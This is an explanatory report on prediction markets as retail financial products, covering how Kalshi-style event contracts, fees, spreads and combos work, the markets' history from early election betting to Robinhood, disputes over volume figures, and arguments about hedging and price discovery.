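# Prediction markets as financial investments: retail trading, speculation and the value of the forecasts

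## How an event contract works and how it differs from a share

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade event contracts. An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The event can be almost anything with a verifiable result, such as an election, an inflation figure, tomorrow's top temperature in a city or a football game. Because a $1 contract ends up worth either $1 or nothing, people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% probability that the event will happen.

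The largest such exchange in the United States is Kalshi, which opened in 2021. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates derivatives, had licensed it in 2020 as a designated contract market, an exchange that may offer derivatives to the general public. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat or, in this case, the outcome of an event. Brokerage apps such as Robinhood now offer event contracts next to shares, and people disagree about whether customers are buying a new kind of financial asset, a bet, a high-risk derivative, or a stake in a forecasting tool. Much of the disagreement is about where a buyer's profit could come from and who would pay it.

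In this report, investment means buying a claim, such as a share or bond, that the buyer expects to earn a return from income, growth or interest. Speculation means taking on a risk in the hope of profiting from a price change or an outcome, without owning anything that produces income. Gambling is harder to define because it overlaps with speculation. As a working definition, a gambler stakes money on an uncertain outcome for the chance of a larger sum, and would have no money at risk on that outcome without the bet. By this definition, a farmer who sells next year's wheat in advance is not gambling, while a city dweller who bets on the wheat price may be speculating, gambling or both.

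### The order book

Every event contract has a Yes side and a No side. Unlike a share, which a company issues, a contract is created when one person who wants Yes and another who wants No put up a dollar between them. Whoever turns out to be right receives the dollar. Until then, Kalshi's clearing arm, Kalshi Klear, holds the money in segregated customer accounts, according to Cash App's *Disclosure* (2026).

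Traders find each other through an order book, a public list of standing offers. A maker posts an offer at a chosen price and waits for a taker to accept it. The taker trades immediately, while the maker may get a better price but may not trade at all.

*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives the example of a Kalshi market on whether monthly inflation for April 2025 would come in above 0.3%. On May 7, six days before the US government published the April consumer price index, a taker could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72 cents. Only 105 Yes contracts, worth $33.60, were available at 32 cents. After that the price rose to 33 cents, with $3,336 worth on offer.

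Buying both sides would have cost $1.04, for a pair certain to pay $1.00. The extra 4 cents are the bid–ask spread, the gap between the prices at which a taker can buy and sell. The exchange does not collect them. The 72-cent No offer came from a maker bidding 28 cents for Yes, and the 32-cent Yes offer came from a maker bidding 68 cents for No, since each offer and its matching bid add up to a dollar. A single maker who placed both bids and had both filled would have paid 96 cents for a pair worth a dollar and kept the 4 cents. Kalshi has advertised this to makers as a way to "lock in guaranteed profits", though the profit is guaranteed only once both orders fill. If news breaks when only one has filled, the maker holds an ordinary one-sided position, which may be a bad one.

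Anyone unhappy with these prices could have posted their own offer, as the makers did. For example, an offer to buy Yes at 30 cents would have lowered the price of No to 70 cents and narrowed the spread to 2 cents.

### Settlement

A holder can sell before the event or wait for settlement, when the exchange pays out. According to Robinhood's *How event contracts work*, the exchange decides the result from a data source named in advance in the contract terms, and a broker cannot overrule it. The exact wording matters because "above 0.3%" means strictly above, so a reading of exactly 0.3% would pay the No side. Under the contract terms, if a match is called off or a player never takes the field, the exchange may refund the money or settle the contract at a value between zero and a dollar.

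### The fee and the break-even chance

The spread is one cost of taking an offer, and the exchange's fee is another. Until April 2025 Kalshi charged takers only. The fee schedule that Kalshi filed with the CFTC gives the formula, with C for the number of contracts and P for the price in dollars:

fee = 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent on the order

A hundred Yes contracts at 32 cents cost $32. The fee is 0.07 × 100 × 0.32 × 0.68 = $1.5232, which rounds up to $1.53. The buyer pays $33.53 in total for contracts that will return $100 or nothing, and breaks even on average only if the true chance of inflation above 0.3% is 33.53%. Kalshi's website, which displays the last traded price as a percentage, showed 28% at the time.

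The same calculation applies to No contracts. A hundred at 72 cents, had that many been on offer, would have cost $73.42 with the fee, so the buyer needed the chance of Yes to be below 26.58% to expect a profit. Anyone who put the chance between 26.58% and 33.53% had no reason to take either offer. Whelan (2023), in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, finds a similar range in which people don't trade, using a mathematical model with a flat fee, and notes the irony that those who stay out have the most accurate beliefs.

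The fee peaks at 1.75 cents per contract when the price is 50 cents, and shrinks as the price approaches zero or $1. As a share of the stake, the fee is 0.07 × (1 − P), so it is heaviest on the cheapest contracts. Someone buying at 10 cents pays 6.3% of the stake, while someone buying at 90 cents pays 0.7%. InGame (2026), a publication that covers the betting industry, concludes that the formula "rewards conviction", which is true for the buyer at 90 cents but not for the buyer at 10 cents.

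Kalshi's standard taker formula has not changed, but after April 2025 the company began charging makers too. Since July 1, 2025, the maker formula has used 0.0175 in place of 0.07, as InGame reported. The maker fee applies only in some markets and only when an order fills, according to Kalshi's *Fees*. The table applies competitors' fee rules, as InGame listed them on September 1, 2026, to the same hundred contracts at 32 cents. Polymarket US is Kalshi's main rival, ForecastEx is the exchange of the broker Interactive Brokers, and FanDuel is a sportsbook company.

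| Platform and role | Rule | Fee on 100 contracts at 32 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, taker | 0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract | $1.53 |
| Kalshi, maker, where makers pay | 0.0175 × P × (1 − P) per contract | $0.39 |
| Polymarket US, taker | 0.05 × P × (1 − P) per contract | about $1.09 |
| Polymarket US, maker | No fee, and a rebate | Less than zero |
| Robinhood | 2 cents per contract | $2.00 |
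| ForecastEx | 1 cent inside the price: Yes and No cost $1.01 together | $1.00, split between the two sides |
| FanDuel Predicts | 2% of the payout, from winners only | $2.00 or nothing |

Someone who sells early on Kalshi or Robinhood generally pays twice, once on the way in and once on the way out.

### Why traders as a group cannot gain

Let q be the true chance of the event. A contract bought at price P then pays q dollars on average, so the expected return is

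q/P − 1

A buyer of Yes at 32 cents has an expected gain of 9.4% if the true chance is 35% and an expected loss of 6.3% if it is 30%. After the fee, the expected gain falls to 4.4% and the expected loss rises to 10.5%. A trader can therefore expect to make money only if their estimate of the chance is more accurate than the one implied by the price.

One trader's gain on an event contract comes from the other trader. In Whelan's description, one person commits P, the other commits 1 − P, and one of them takes the whole dollar. If the probability of Yes is q, the Yes buyer's expected gain is q − P, and the No buyer's is (1 − q) − (1 − P), which is P − q. These sum to zero whatever the value of q and however skilled the traders are. Before fees, Kalshi's participants "simply swap money", as Bürgi and colleagues put it. After fees, they lose money as a group. In the inflation example, the two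 sides put in $32 and $68, plus a fee of $1.53, and take out $100.

The two sides' gains and losses cancel in dollars but not in percentages. Suppose a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time. Its buyers lose 40% of their money on average, while those on the other side, who paid 95 cents, gain 2.1%. The simple average of those returns is about −19%, even though the two sides together have lost no money. Studies that average returns across contracts can therefore report large losses even before fees.

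### Interest on open positions

Exchanges bring in money from outside the trade in one way, by paying customers interest. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on idle cash and open positions if the customer's average monthly balance is at least $250, and it can change the rate at any time. ForecastEx pays 3.14% on positions, according to InGame, while Polymarket US and DraftKings pay nothing. When Kalshi introduced its scheme, at 4.05%, it announced that prediction markets were "no longer a zero-sum game".

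Interest on short trades is tiny. Six days of interest on $32 is about 2 cents, against a fee of $1.53. Interest can matter over longer periods. The two sides of the inflation trade had a combined $100 in it, which at 3.50% would earn back the fee in a little over five months if both accounts qualified. The Yes buyer alone, with $32 in the trade, would need about sixteen months.

Kalshi's claim is true only of the account, because a customer who leaves the money there in cash earns the same 3.50% without buying a contract. The interest does remove a disadvantage of long contracts, since money held in one for a year used to earn nothing. The rate is also higher than many people get elsewhere. Interactive Brokers' *Interest Rates*, in a comparison from November 2026, lists Schwab, Bank of America and several others at between 0.01% and 0.05% on uninvested cash.

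### Combination contracts

A combination contract, or combo, bundles several events and pays in full only if all of them happen. Sports bettors call this a parlay and each event a leg. According to Kalshi's *Combos*, the payout is the product of what the legs pay. Three winning legs give 1 × 1 × 1, a full dollar, and a single losing leg makes the payout zero. If one leg settles at 70 cents because a player did not appear, and the others win, the combo pays 70 cents.

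When a customer invents a new combination, there are few standing offers for it, so the customer asks for a quote and other participants may answer with a price. Combinations are difficult to price when their legs are connected. Two unrelated coin flips both come up heads a quarter of the time, which is the product of their separate chances. Multiplying the chances of a quarterback having a big day and his team winning gives the wrong answer, because those events are related.

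Small overcharges on each leg of a combo also compound. If every leg has a true chance of 50% and the buyer pays as though it were 52%, the expected loss is 3.8% on one leg, 17.8% on five and 32.4% on ten, the most Robinhood allows in a custom combo, according to its *Trading event contracts*. This compounding helps explain why Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*, calls the parlay the most profitable product in regulated sports betting. Polymarket US opened combos to all its customers on August 21, 2026. The same day, Kalshi began charging makers on its combos at half the taker's rate, with an exemption for unconnected legs on professional football.

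Polymarket's early figures also show how much trading volume depends on the method of counting. It reported $8.7 million of combo volume. This is notional volume, which counts the full dollar that each contract could pay. Taker volume, which counts only what takers staked, was $1.2 million. Takers paid about 14 cents per contract on average, so makers had to put up the other 86. The gap is therefore not necessarily a sign of thin retail demand, although Tupikova reads it as one.

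### Shares, bonds, insurance, futures and bets

| | Where a return comes from | Who stands on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Share | The company's profits, through dividends or growth | The previous owner, or the company when it issues the share |
| Bond | Interest | The borrower, who owes the money |
| Insurance policy | No gain on average; a payment when the holder suffers a loss | An insurer that pools many premiums |
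| Futures contract | A price change, at another trader's expense | Another trader |
| Sportsbook bet | The bookmaker's money | The bookmaker |
| Event contract | The other side's stake | Another member of the exchange |

Shareholders and bondholders can all make money over the years, even without special insight, because companies earn profits and borrowers pay interest. An event contract brings in no money from outside the trade. Holding it for longer does not make it grow, and on a fixed date it pays a dollar or nothing.

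Insurance can be worth buying even though the buyer loses money on average, because the policyholder already carries a risk, such as fire, and pays to get rid of it. Event contracts can serve a similar purpose. Kalshi's *Who are you trading with?* describes hedgers, people already exposed to inflation, interest rates or hurricanes, who will pay slightly more than a fair price for protection. The payout matches the holder's loss less closely than an insurance policy's would, because an insurer pays for the damage, while the contract pays a fixed dollar however much or little the holder has lost.

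An event contract most closely resembles a futures contract, which is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Futures contracts are also zero-sum before fees and produce no income. Being zero-sum therefore means that event contracts are not investments in the sense used here, but it does not by itself make them gambling. Unlike an event contract, a futures contract gains or loses in proportion to how far the price moves, so a grain merchant can match it to the size of the risk on stored grain.

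Unlike an exchange, a sportsbook takes the other side of every bet itself, as the newsletter How Gambling Works explains. Kalshi states that its customers always trade against another member, but that member may be a professional. One professional trader told InGame that "sometimes your peer is a shop like ours", and a separate company, Kalshi Trading, also makes markets on the exchange.

A taker can pay about the same at a bookmaker as on an exchange. Bookmakers typically require a $110 stake to win $100 on either team, which is like charging $1.048 for both sides of a contract. On a busy Kalshi market with a 1-cent spread, Yes and No at around 50 cents each cost $1.045 together, including the taker's fees. The inflation pair, which had a wider spread, cost $1.07.

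## How ordinary investors came to trade forecasts

Between the Civil War and the Second World War, Americans bet on presidential elections through Wall Street brokers. The economists Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf reconstructed this trade from old newspapers in *Historical Presidential Betting Markets* (2004). Much of the betting took place among the brokers of the Curb Exchange, who for decades traded shares on the street outside the main stock exchange. Betting commissioners matched the two sides, held the stakes and typically kept 5% of the winnings. In 1916 bettors staked $165 million in 2002 dollars.

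Newspapers printed the odds almost daily before an election, and the odds were good forecasts. A candidate whom bettors clearly favored a month ahead lost only once, in 1916. Most of the people who placed large bets worked in finance, business or politics, and they and the newspapers called it betting. Election betting faded around 1940. By then opinion polls gave newspapers another source of forecasts, and New York had legalized betting at racetracks, which let gamblers bet far more often than every four years.

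### Small markets, 1988 to 2020

Election trading returned in 1988, when economists at the University of Iowa opened the Iowa Presidential Stock Market as an experiment. Members of the university traded contracts on the race between George Bush and Michael Dukakis. The CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) says that people have sought guidance from the agency's staff about prediction markets since the early 1990s. Iowa was one of the first to ask. The staff wrote that they would not act against the market as long as it remained an academic project with small stakes.

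The limit was $500 per person. Someone skilled enough to expect a 5% gain could make about $25 from a full account, too little for a professional trader to live on. The university charged no commission, so it had no commercial reason to look for more customers. Participants knew they were taking part in research.

HedgeStreet, a California company, tried to sell event contracts as protection for households. In February 2004 it became the first prediction market the CFTC designated as a contract market, the kind of license Kalshi now holds. Its contracts, called hedgelets, paid $10 depending on figures such as house prices in a given city, mortgage rates or the price of gasoline. A family worried about fuel costs could buy contracts that paid out if gasoline became more expensive.

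Trading volume stayed low. A homeowner would have needed 2,000 winning contracts to offset a $20,000 fall in the value of a home, and somebody willing to take the other side of all of them. Speculators usually take the other side, but few people speculate for fun on regional house prices. HedgeStreet stopped trading in 2007. The British trading company IG Group then bought it, renamed it Nadex and concentrated on short-term contracts on currencies, commodities and stock indexes. The CFTC refused to let Nadex list contracts on the 2012 elections.

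Intrade, an exchange in Dublin, offered contracts on the popular subjects that HedgeStreet lacked, but it had no American license. Journalists quoted its odds throughout the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns, and many of its customers were American. The CFTC sued Intrade in November 2012 for offering unlicensed options to Americans, and Intrade told its American customers to close their accounts. It shut down in March 2013 after finding irregularities in its finances.

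PredictIt, which Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand opened in 2014, offered Americans political contracts under a staff letter like Iowa's. Each contract was limited to 5,000 traders, who could put in no more than $850 each, so it could hold at most $4.25 million. PredictIt also took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals. A trader who spotted a badly wrong price could do little to correct it and would earn little for trying. The $850 limit did protect reckless customers by capping their losses on each contract.

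### Elections, sports and combinations

Kalshi obtained its license in November 2020. Like HedgeStreet, it could charge fees, advertise and raise money from investors. It had no cap like those at Iowa and PredictIt, so it could accept stakes large enough to attract professional firms. It could also add contracts quickly. According to the CFTC, licensed exchanges have been able since 2000 to certify themselves that a new contract complies with the law and list it the next business day. Before then, they needed the agency's approval for each contract.

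The license alone cannot explain Kalshi's later growth, because HedgeStreet had much the same rights. Kalshi opened in 2021 with contracts on topics such as inflation, interest rates and the weather, and its trading stayed modest for three years. The CFTC blocked its contracts on control of Congress in 2023. A federal court overturned that decision in September 2024, and Kalshi was offering election contracts a month before the vote.

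By then Polymarket had shown how much money an election could attract. Shayne Coplan had founded it in 2020 as an exchange where customers trade with cryptocurrency. Under a 2022 settlement with the CFTC, it was supposed to keep Americans out. One French trader staked more than $30 million there on a Donald Trump victory, about 35,000 times PredictIt's limit per contract.

Combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $0.9 billion in September 2024 to $4.7 billion in November, according to the Pew Research Center analysis *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026). By February 2025 it had fallen to $1.7 billion, still about twice the level of the previous summer, so some of the new customers had stayed, but they had much less to trade.

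Sports gave ordinary investors something to trade every day. Crypto.com, a cryptocurrency company that had bought Nadex, listed a contract on the Super Bowl in December 2024, and Kalshi began offering sports contracts in January 2025. A contract on a game settles within hours and frees the winner's money for another trade, while a contract on the next president can tie it up for years. Kalshi offered its sports contracts even in California and Texas, where online sportsbooks are illegal, although states and courts dispute its right to do so. Its trading volume was $4.47 billion in the third quarter of 2025, by InGame's count, and almost as much in October alone, during the football season.

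Kalshi added combination contracts later that year. In the third quarter of 2026, it handled about $142 billion of trading, including about $68 billion in combinations (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*). The total was about 32 times that of a year earlier, or about 17 times without combinations.

### Event contracts in brokerage apps

Much of the early growth came through Robinhood, a broker whose customers already had money in their accounts and were used to trading shares on their phones. They didn't have to find a specialist exchange or send money abroad. Robinhood first offered contracts on the 2024 presidential election, and in March 2025 it opened a prediction markets hub with Kalshi, according to GamesHub's *Robinhood Q3 2025*. Vlad Tenev, the chief executive, said Robinhood had over 26 million US customers, according to Fortune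 (2025).

By October 2025, more than 55% of Kalshi's volume came through Robinhood, according to a calculation in *What Robinhood Said About Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*, an issue of the newsletter The Event Horizon. Robinhood's customers traded 2.3 billion contracts in the third quarter of 2025. Roberts (2026) reported that they traded 9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and 13 billion in the second. In the third quarter of 2026, they traded 16.4 billion.

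Robinhood's revenue from event contracts in that last quarter was $173 million, according to EconoTimes' *Robinhood Event Contracts Reach 16.4 Billion as Crypto Volume Falls* (2026). Cryptocurrency trading, which had been one of the company's main attractions for speculators, brought in $120 million.

Robinhood's revenue works out at about one cent per contract, as it did in 2025, when the company earned $120 million on $12 billion of contracts, by InGame's figures. Customers paid about two cents per contract and the exchange received the rest, so Robinhood had a reason to own an exchange. It set up Rothera with the trading firm Susquehanna, and the exchange handled over 6.4 billion contracts between its launch and late October 2026. Robinhood also received a 1% stake in Crypto.com and its prediction market, OG.com, and can earn up to 10% depending on how closely the companies work together.

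Robinhood's finance chief, Shiv Verma, told analysts in October 2026 that the "vast majority" of its customers' trades would go through those two exchanges by early 2027, and the change had already begun. Even if all 16.4 billion of Robinhood's third-quarter contracts had traded on Kalshi, they would have made up at most 12% of Kalshi's volume. Sacra's investor research report *Kalshi at $3.5B/year* puts Robinhood's share of Kalshi's volume in mid-2026 at 25%, perhaps because it gives combinations less weight. On either figure, Kalshi depended on Robinhood much less than it had a year before.

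Different sellers described the product differently. Curb brokers' customers were betting, Iowa's were taking part in an experiment, and HedgeStreet's were supposed to be protecting themselves against rising prices. In 2025 Tenev told investors that he loved "being early" to a new asset class, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Says Prediction Markets Are Its Fastest-Growing Business Ever*. In its 2026 proposal, the CFTC described prediction markets as increasingly popular "as a financial asset class" and as a source of information. Robinhood plans contracts on individual companies' earnings and revenue, which would let customers trade forecasts of a company's results alongside its shares.

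Other companies now sell event contracts to their own customers. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase reported annualized prediction-market revenue of more than $200 million, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase Prediction-Market Revenue Exceeds $200 Million at an Annual Rate* (2026). Robinhood's quarterly figure is about $690 million when annualized. Sportsbook companies have also entered the market. DraftKings' prediction business handled $872 million in November 2026, according to figures from the bank Macquarie cited in Sieroty's *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (2026).

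### Why counts of the same month differ

Published totals for prediction market trading in the same month can differ by a factor of five. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reports that the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in Kalshi, put trading in October 2026 at $123.6 billion, more than in all of 2024 and 2025 combined. Macquarie counted $30.8 billion for November, an increase of 22% by its count, which implies about $25 billion for October.

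| Period | Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Over $25 billion | Trading on all CFTC-registered prediction markets | CFTC |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About $142 billion | Notional volume on Kalshi | Gouker |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.4 billion contracts | Contracts that Robinhood's customers traded | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | $123.6 billion | Notional volume across the industry | Basis Desk |
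| October 2026 | About $25 billion | Consumer volume, worked back from November | Sieroty |
| November 2026 | $30.8 billion | Consumer volume | Sieroty |
| November 2026 | $20.1 billion | Taker volume on Kalshi | Sieroty |

The totals differ mainly because some count notional volume, the full payout, and others count taker volume, the money that takers spent. The a16z figure is notional. Sieroty does not define Macquarie's "consumer volume", but it appears to be a total of taker volume, because Kalshi's $20.1 billion of taker volume is 65% of $30.8 billion and Macquarie puts Kalshi's market share at 65%.

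Combinations widen the gap between notional volume and taker volume because they are cheap. Takers paid 14 cents for Polymarket's early combinations, so each dollar they spent added about $7 to notional volume. Suppose that takers pay 14 cents for all combinations and 50 cents for everything else, and that combinations make up 48% of notional volume, as they did on Kalshi in the third quarter. Notional volume would then be about three times taker volume. It would be five times as large only if average prices were even lower or the two counts covered different trades.

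The second explanation is plausible, because the CFTC counts only the markets registered with it, while the Pew analysis also covers Polymarket's international exchange. In December 2025, researchers at Paradigm, another investor in Kalshi, found that popular dashboards had also been double-counting Polymarket's volume, because its records list each trade once for the maker and once for the taker.

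There is a similar confusion about the Robinhood figure, which Gouker gives as $16.4 billion of trading volume. The company reported 16.4 billion contracts, each of which could pay up to a dollar. If the average price were 50 cents, customers would have spent about $8 billion. They could have deposited much less than that, because the same money can pay for many trades. A customer who buys $50 of contracts, sells them for $50 and does this ten times adds at least $500 to taker volume without depositing any more money.

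The totals still show growth if the method stays the same, but they are less useful for comparing prediction markets with other markets. The CFTC compares the $25 billion total for 2025 with about $31 trillion of notional value in the futures market it regulates, which makes prediction markets less than 0.1% of the total. Judging by InGame's figures for Kalshi, about two-thirds of that $25 billion came in the last three months of the year.

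### From sports to other subjects

Sports' share of Kalshi's taker volume fell from 91% at the beginning of 2026 to 61% in October and 58% in November, when the volume was $11.7 billion for sports and $8.4 billion for everything else. Across the industry, monthly sports trading still rose 284% in a year to $18.8 billion, slightly more than the $18.1 billion that Americans staked with online sportsbooks that month. Trading on other subjects grew much faster, from roughly half a billion dollars in November 2025 to $12 billion a year later, if the growth rates that Sieroty reports are correct.

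At Robinhood, contracts on subjects other than sports also rose, from 15% of its trading in the second quarter of 2026 to about 30% in the third. The sports calendar probably accounts for part of this, since the World Cup made June its busiest month. The Pew analysis likewise attributes the growth in trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, from $26 billion in May to $53 billion in July, mostly to sports.

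The $8.4 billion on Kalshi may not all be trading in political and economic forecasts. Kalshi also offers cryptocurrency perpetual futures, which follow a price, have no end date and are not event contracts. Sacra puts their volume at about $7 billion a month. If Macquarie included them, much of the apparent move away from sports went into ordinary speculation on cryptocurrency prices.

Elections cannot account for most of the trading. Kalshi and Polymarket together handled $2.7 billion in trades on the 2026 elections over the entire campaign, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026). In July 2026 alone, the two exchanges handled about twenty times that amount in total.

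The 2024 elections attracted $8.5 billion, but that total is not directly comparable with the 2026 figure because 2026 had no presidential race. The Pew data, which begin in July 2024, show a large increase in trading on races for offices that were on the ballot in both years.

| Office | 2024 elections | 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|
| President | $7.96 billion | None |
| Congress | $379 million | $1.87 billion |
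| Governor | $4 million | $638 million |
| All races, including others | $8.46 billion | $2.69 billion |

Trading on Congress rose almost fivefold from 2024 to 2026. Trading on governors' races also jumped, but that increase is harder to interpret because 36 states elected governors in 2026 and only 11 did in 2024. By early November 2026, traders had also traded $3.1 billion in contracts on the 2028 presidential election, more than on all the 2026 races combined. Presidential elections evidently draw far more money than other races, even two years in advance.

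### The age of the customers

In March 2026 about 24% of Kalshi's customers were under 25, compared with roughly 7% at the sportsbooks DraftKings and FanDuel, according to a note from the investment bank Citizens JMP summarized in *Only $500K+ Traders Make Money on Prediction Markets, Report Finds* (Chepkova, 2026). Age limits explain some of the difference. Kalshi accepts customers from 18, while most states that allow online sports betting set the minimum at 21, so a 19-year-old who is too young to use a sportsbook there can still trade a contract on the same game.

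App downloads show how quickly the audience has grown. People downloaded Kalshi's app 6.3 million times in the six months to February 2026, while downloads of sportsbook apps fell from the year before. The sports companies have since partly recovered. In one week around the end of November, Kalshi had 501,000 downloads, or 38% of those in its category, while the fantasy sports app PrizePicks and the sportsbooks DraftKings, FanDuel and bet365 together had 43%. Downloads don't measure trading, and many people install several of these apps to compare prices or collect sign-up offers.

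New York City Council investigators reported in November 2026 that prediction-market companies had used deceptive marketing to create "buzz" among young people (Gouker, 2026, *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*). Kalshi had introduced new protections for customers aged 18 to 20 in October. The council called a hearing for December 14 on a bill to regulate the companies' advertising, and described the bill as the first of its kind in the country.

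## The case that event contracts are a new class of financial asset

The CFTC calls prediction markets a "financial asset class", and it can be right even if event contracts are not investments in the sense used here. Gold and foreign currency produce no income either, but people own them, trade them and use them to change the risks they carry. The CFTC, the exchanges and the brokers argue that event contracts are useful in similar ways.

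### What supporters say the contracts are good for

The CFTC's main example is hedging. It says event contracts let people protect themselves against "a wide array of events for which no traditional financial instrument otherwise exists", from elections and the weather to cultural trends and sport.

Kalshi's founders, Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara, trace their company to this gap. In an interview transcript published by Citadel Securities, *Turning Events Into Assets* (2025), they recall clients calling Goldman Sachs in 2016 to ask for protection against Brexit or exposure to a Trump victory. The bank assembled a substitute, such as a position that gained if the S&P 500 fell, and charged heavily for it. Trump won, share prices rose, and clients who had been right about the election lost money. An event contract would have paid them, although the bank's position would have been more useful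 to a client worried mainly about share prices.

Event contracts also benefit people who don't trade. The CFTC argues that trading produces prices that news media, sports leagues and financial institutions can use as information, a process called price discovery. Kalshi reports that about three-quarters of its users have never deposited money and only follow the prices, according to Finance Magnates' *75% of Kalshi Users Never Trade*. The value of this information depends on how accurate the prices are and whether anyone can use them to make a decision. A company can use the chance of a recession in its planning, but few people have plans that depend on whether a football team will win on Sunday.

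Supporters also contrast exchanges with sportsbooks, which keep the money their customers lose. "Our revenue is not equal to customers' losses," Mansour said, because Kalshi collects its fee whoever wins. That is true of any single trade, but members as a group lose exactly what they pay in fees, not counting interest. Kalshi has no reason to want a particular customer to lose, but it benefits when customers trade often.

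For the same reason, Kalshi can welcome winners. Sportsbooks often restrict customers who win regularly, while Mansour spoke proudly of a three-person team making $60 million to $70 million a year on his exchange. This would appeal to a skilled trader, but the team's winnings came from other members, who would never have had to bet against it at a sportsbook.

### Arrow's securities and Shiller's macro markets

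Economists were studying contracts like these decades before Kalshi. In *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing*, first presented in 1952, Arrow (1964) imagined a future that could turn out in several ways, which he called states. People could protect themselves completely if they could trade a claim on every good in every state, such as a ton of wheat delivered only if the harvest fails. With 10 states and 20 goods, that would take 200 markets.

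Arrow showed that far fewer markets would do. Each state could have one security, which would pay one unit of money if that state occurred and nothing otherwise. Once people knew which state had occurred, they could spend the money in ordinary markets for goods. With 10 states and 20 goods, this takes 10 markets for the securities and 20 for the goods, or 30 instead of 200. Any other security, such as a share that pays a different amount in each state, is a bundle of these simple ones.

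A Yes contract is an Arrow security for a world with two states. Arrow showed that a full set of his securities should cost one unit of money, because otherwise traders could profit by switching between the set and cash. For the same reason, a Yes and No pair should cost a dollar before trading costs.

He proved that perfectly competitive markets in these securities can achieve any optimal division of risk, meaning one where no other division would make everyone better off. His proof assumed that people dislike risk and that there is a security for every state, although he later added that a market with many small participants can work without the first assumption. Townsend, in *On the Optimality of Forward Markets*, noted that economists had often remarked on how few such claims people actively trade, and event contracts have increased that number.

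Arrow's theorem supports event contracts less strongly than it may seem to, because Arrow judged each person's welfare by that person's own beliefs. Two people with no risk to hedge who disagree about an election can both expect to gain from a bet, so the bet counts as an improvement, even though at most one of them can be right to expect a profit. Mansour wants to "financialize everything" and let people trade on any disagreement. Arrow's framework allows such trades, but the case it provides is much stronger for trades that move a risk to someone better able to bear it.

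The Yale economist Robert Shiller proposed markets for large risks of that kind in 1993. *Macro Markets and Financial Security* (Athanasoulis, Shiller and van Wincoop, 1999) pointed out that corporate profits were less than 10% of national income, so even someone with a diversified share portfolio is exposed to the fortunes of one occupation, region and country. In a "macro market", an investor could buy a claim on, say, US national income and receive a fixed fraction of that income for as long as they held the claim. Americans would sell claims on their own country's income and buy claims on everyone else's, probably through a pension fund or insurer.

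The risk they wanted to cover is large. They estimated how far a country's growth over 35 years could depart unpredictably from its group's. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, was 16.4% for a group of 21 mostly rich countries and 33% for a broader group of 49.

Kalshi's contracts on inflation and recessions cover some of the same subjects as Shiller's claims, but Shiller's would work more like shares, paying income indefinitely and changing in price with the country's prospects. A recession contract pays a dollar once, so a worker trying to protect a lifetime's wages would have to keep buying new ones. *Macro markets and financial security* lists contract enforcement among the obstacles to markets like Shiller's. Kalshi avoids that problem by collecting the whole dollar in advance, which is practical for a contract lasting a few weeks but would be very expensive for one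 lasting decades.

### A hedge against a government shutdown

Suppose a contractor would lose $10,000 of work if the federal government shut down. "Yes" contracts on a shutdown cost 30 cents each, and the contractor buys 10,000 of them for $3,000.

| | Shutdown | No shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Lost work | −$10,000 | $0 |
| Payout from the contracts | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Cost of the contracts | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |
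| Total | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |

The contractor loses $3,000 whether or not there is a shutdown, or $3,147 with Kalshi's standard taker fee. Whether the certainty is worth that much depends on the true chance of a shutdown and on how badly the unhedged loss would hurt. If the chance is 25%, a contractor who doesn't hedge loses $2,500 on average, $647 less than one who does. If the chance is above 31.47%, the hedge makes money on average and is worth buying even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

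Economists often assume that losing a given share of one's money hurts equally whether one is rich or poor. On that assumption, a contractor with $20,000 in total would pay up to $3,182 to remove a 25% chance of losing $10,000, so a hedge that costs $3,147 is just worth buying. A contractor with $100,000 would pay only about $2,600 and should take the risk. Hedging makes most sense for people who would miss a payroll or have to borrow at a high rate if the bad event happened. They must also be able to spare the $3,147 in advance.

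The example assumes that every shutdown costs $10,000. A one-day shutdown might cost the contractor nothing, but the contract would still pay out in full, while a two-month shutdown might cost $50,000. Kalshi has also offered contracts on how long a shutdown would last, and buying contracts for several different lengths would match the payout more closely to the loss. But each contract needs enough sellers, and the contractor pays a fee on each one.

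### Who hedges, and how much

One of the best-documented hedges covers a football coach's bonuses. *LSU Football Coach Kiffin’s Bonuses Hedged Using $3 Million Kalshi Trades* (O'Boyle, 2026) reported that Lane Kiffin's contract with Louisiana State University includes a $3 million bonus for winning the national championship, with smaller bonuses for reaching earlier rounds. In the summer of 2026, a firm that helps teams with such risks made five trades on Kalshi, one for each stage, so the payouts closely match the bonuses. The firm put up $662,500 and a market maker put up $2.34 million. The trades will pay a total of $3 million if the team wins the title.

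The university's athletics staff could not have made these trades, because Kalshi bans employees of the teams involved. The ban keeps people who can influence a result from trading on it, but those people often work for the organizations with the most risk to hedge.

Game Point Capital, which insures teams against having to pay bonuses, expects to hedge about $30 million a year through Kalshi, according to O'Boyle (2026), in *Kalshi To Give Rebates To Sportsbooks*. Game Point sold this insurance before sports event contracts existed, and passed on the risk through markets such as Lloyd's of London. Mansour called that older market restrictive and opaque, according to The Block's *Kalshi inks sports hedging deal with Game Point* (2026). Kalshi may well offer better prices, but insurance already covered bonuses, so they are not a risk that "no traditional financial instrument" covers.

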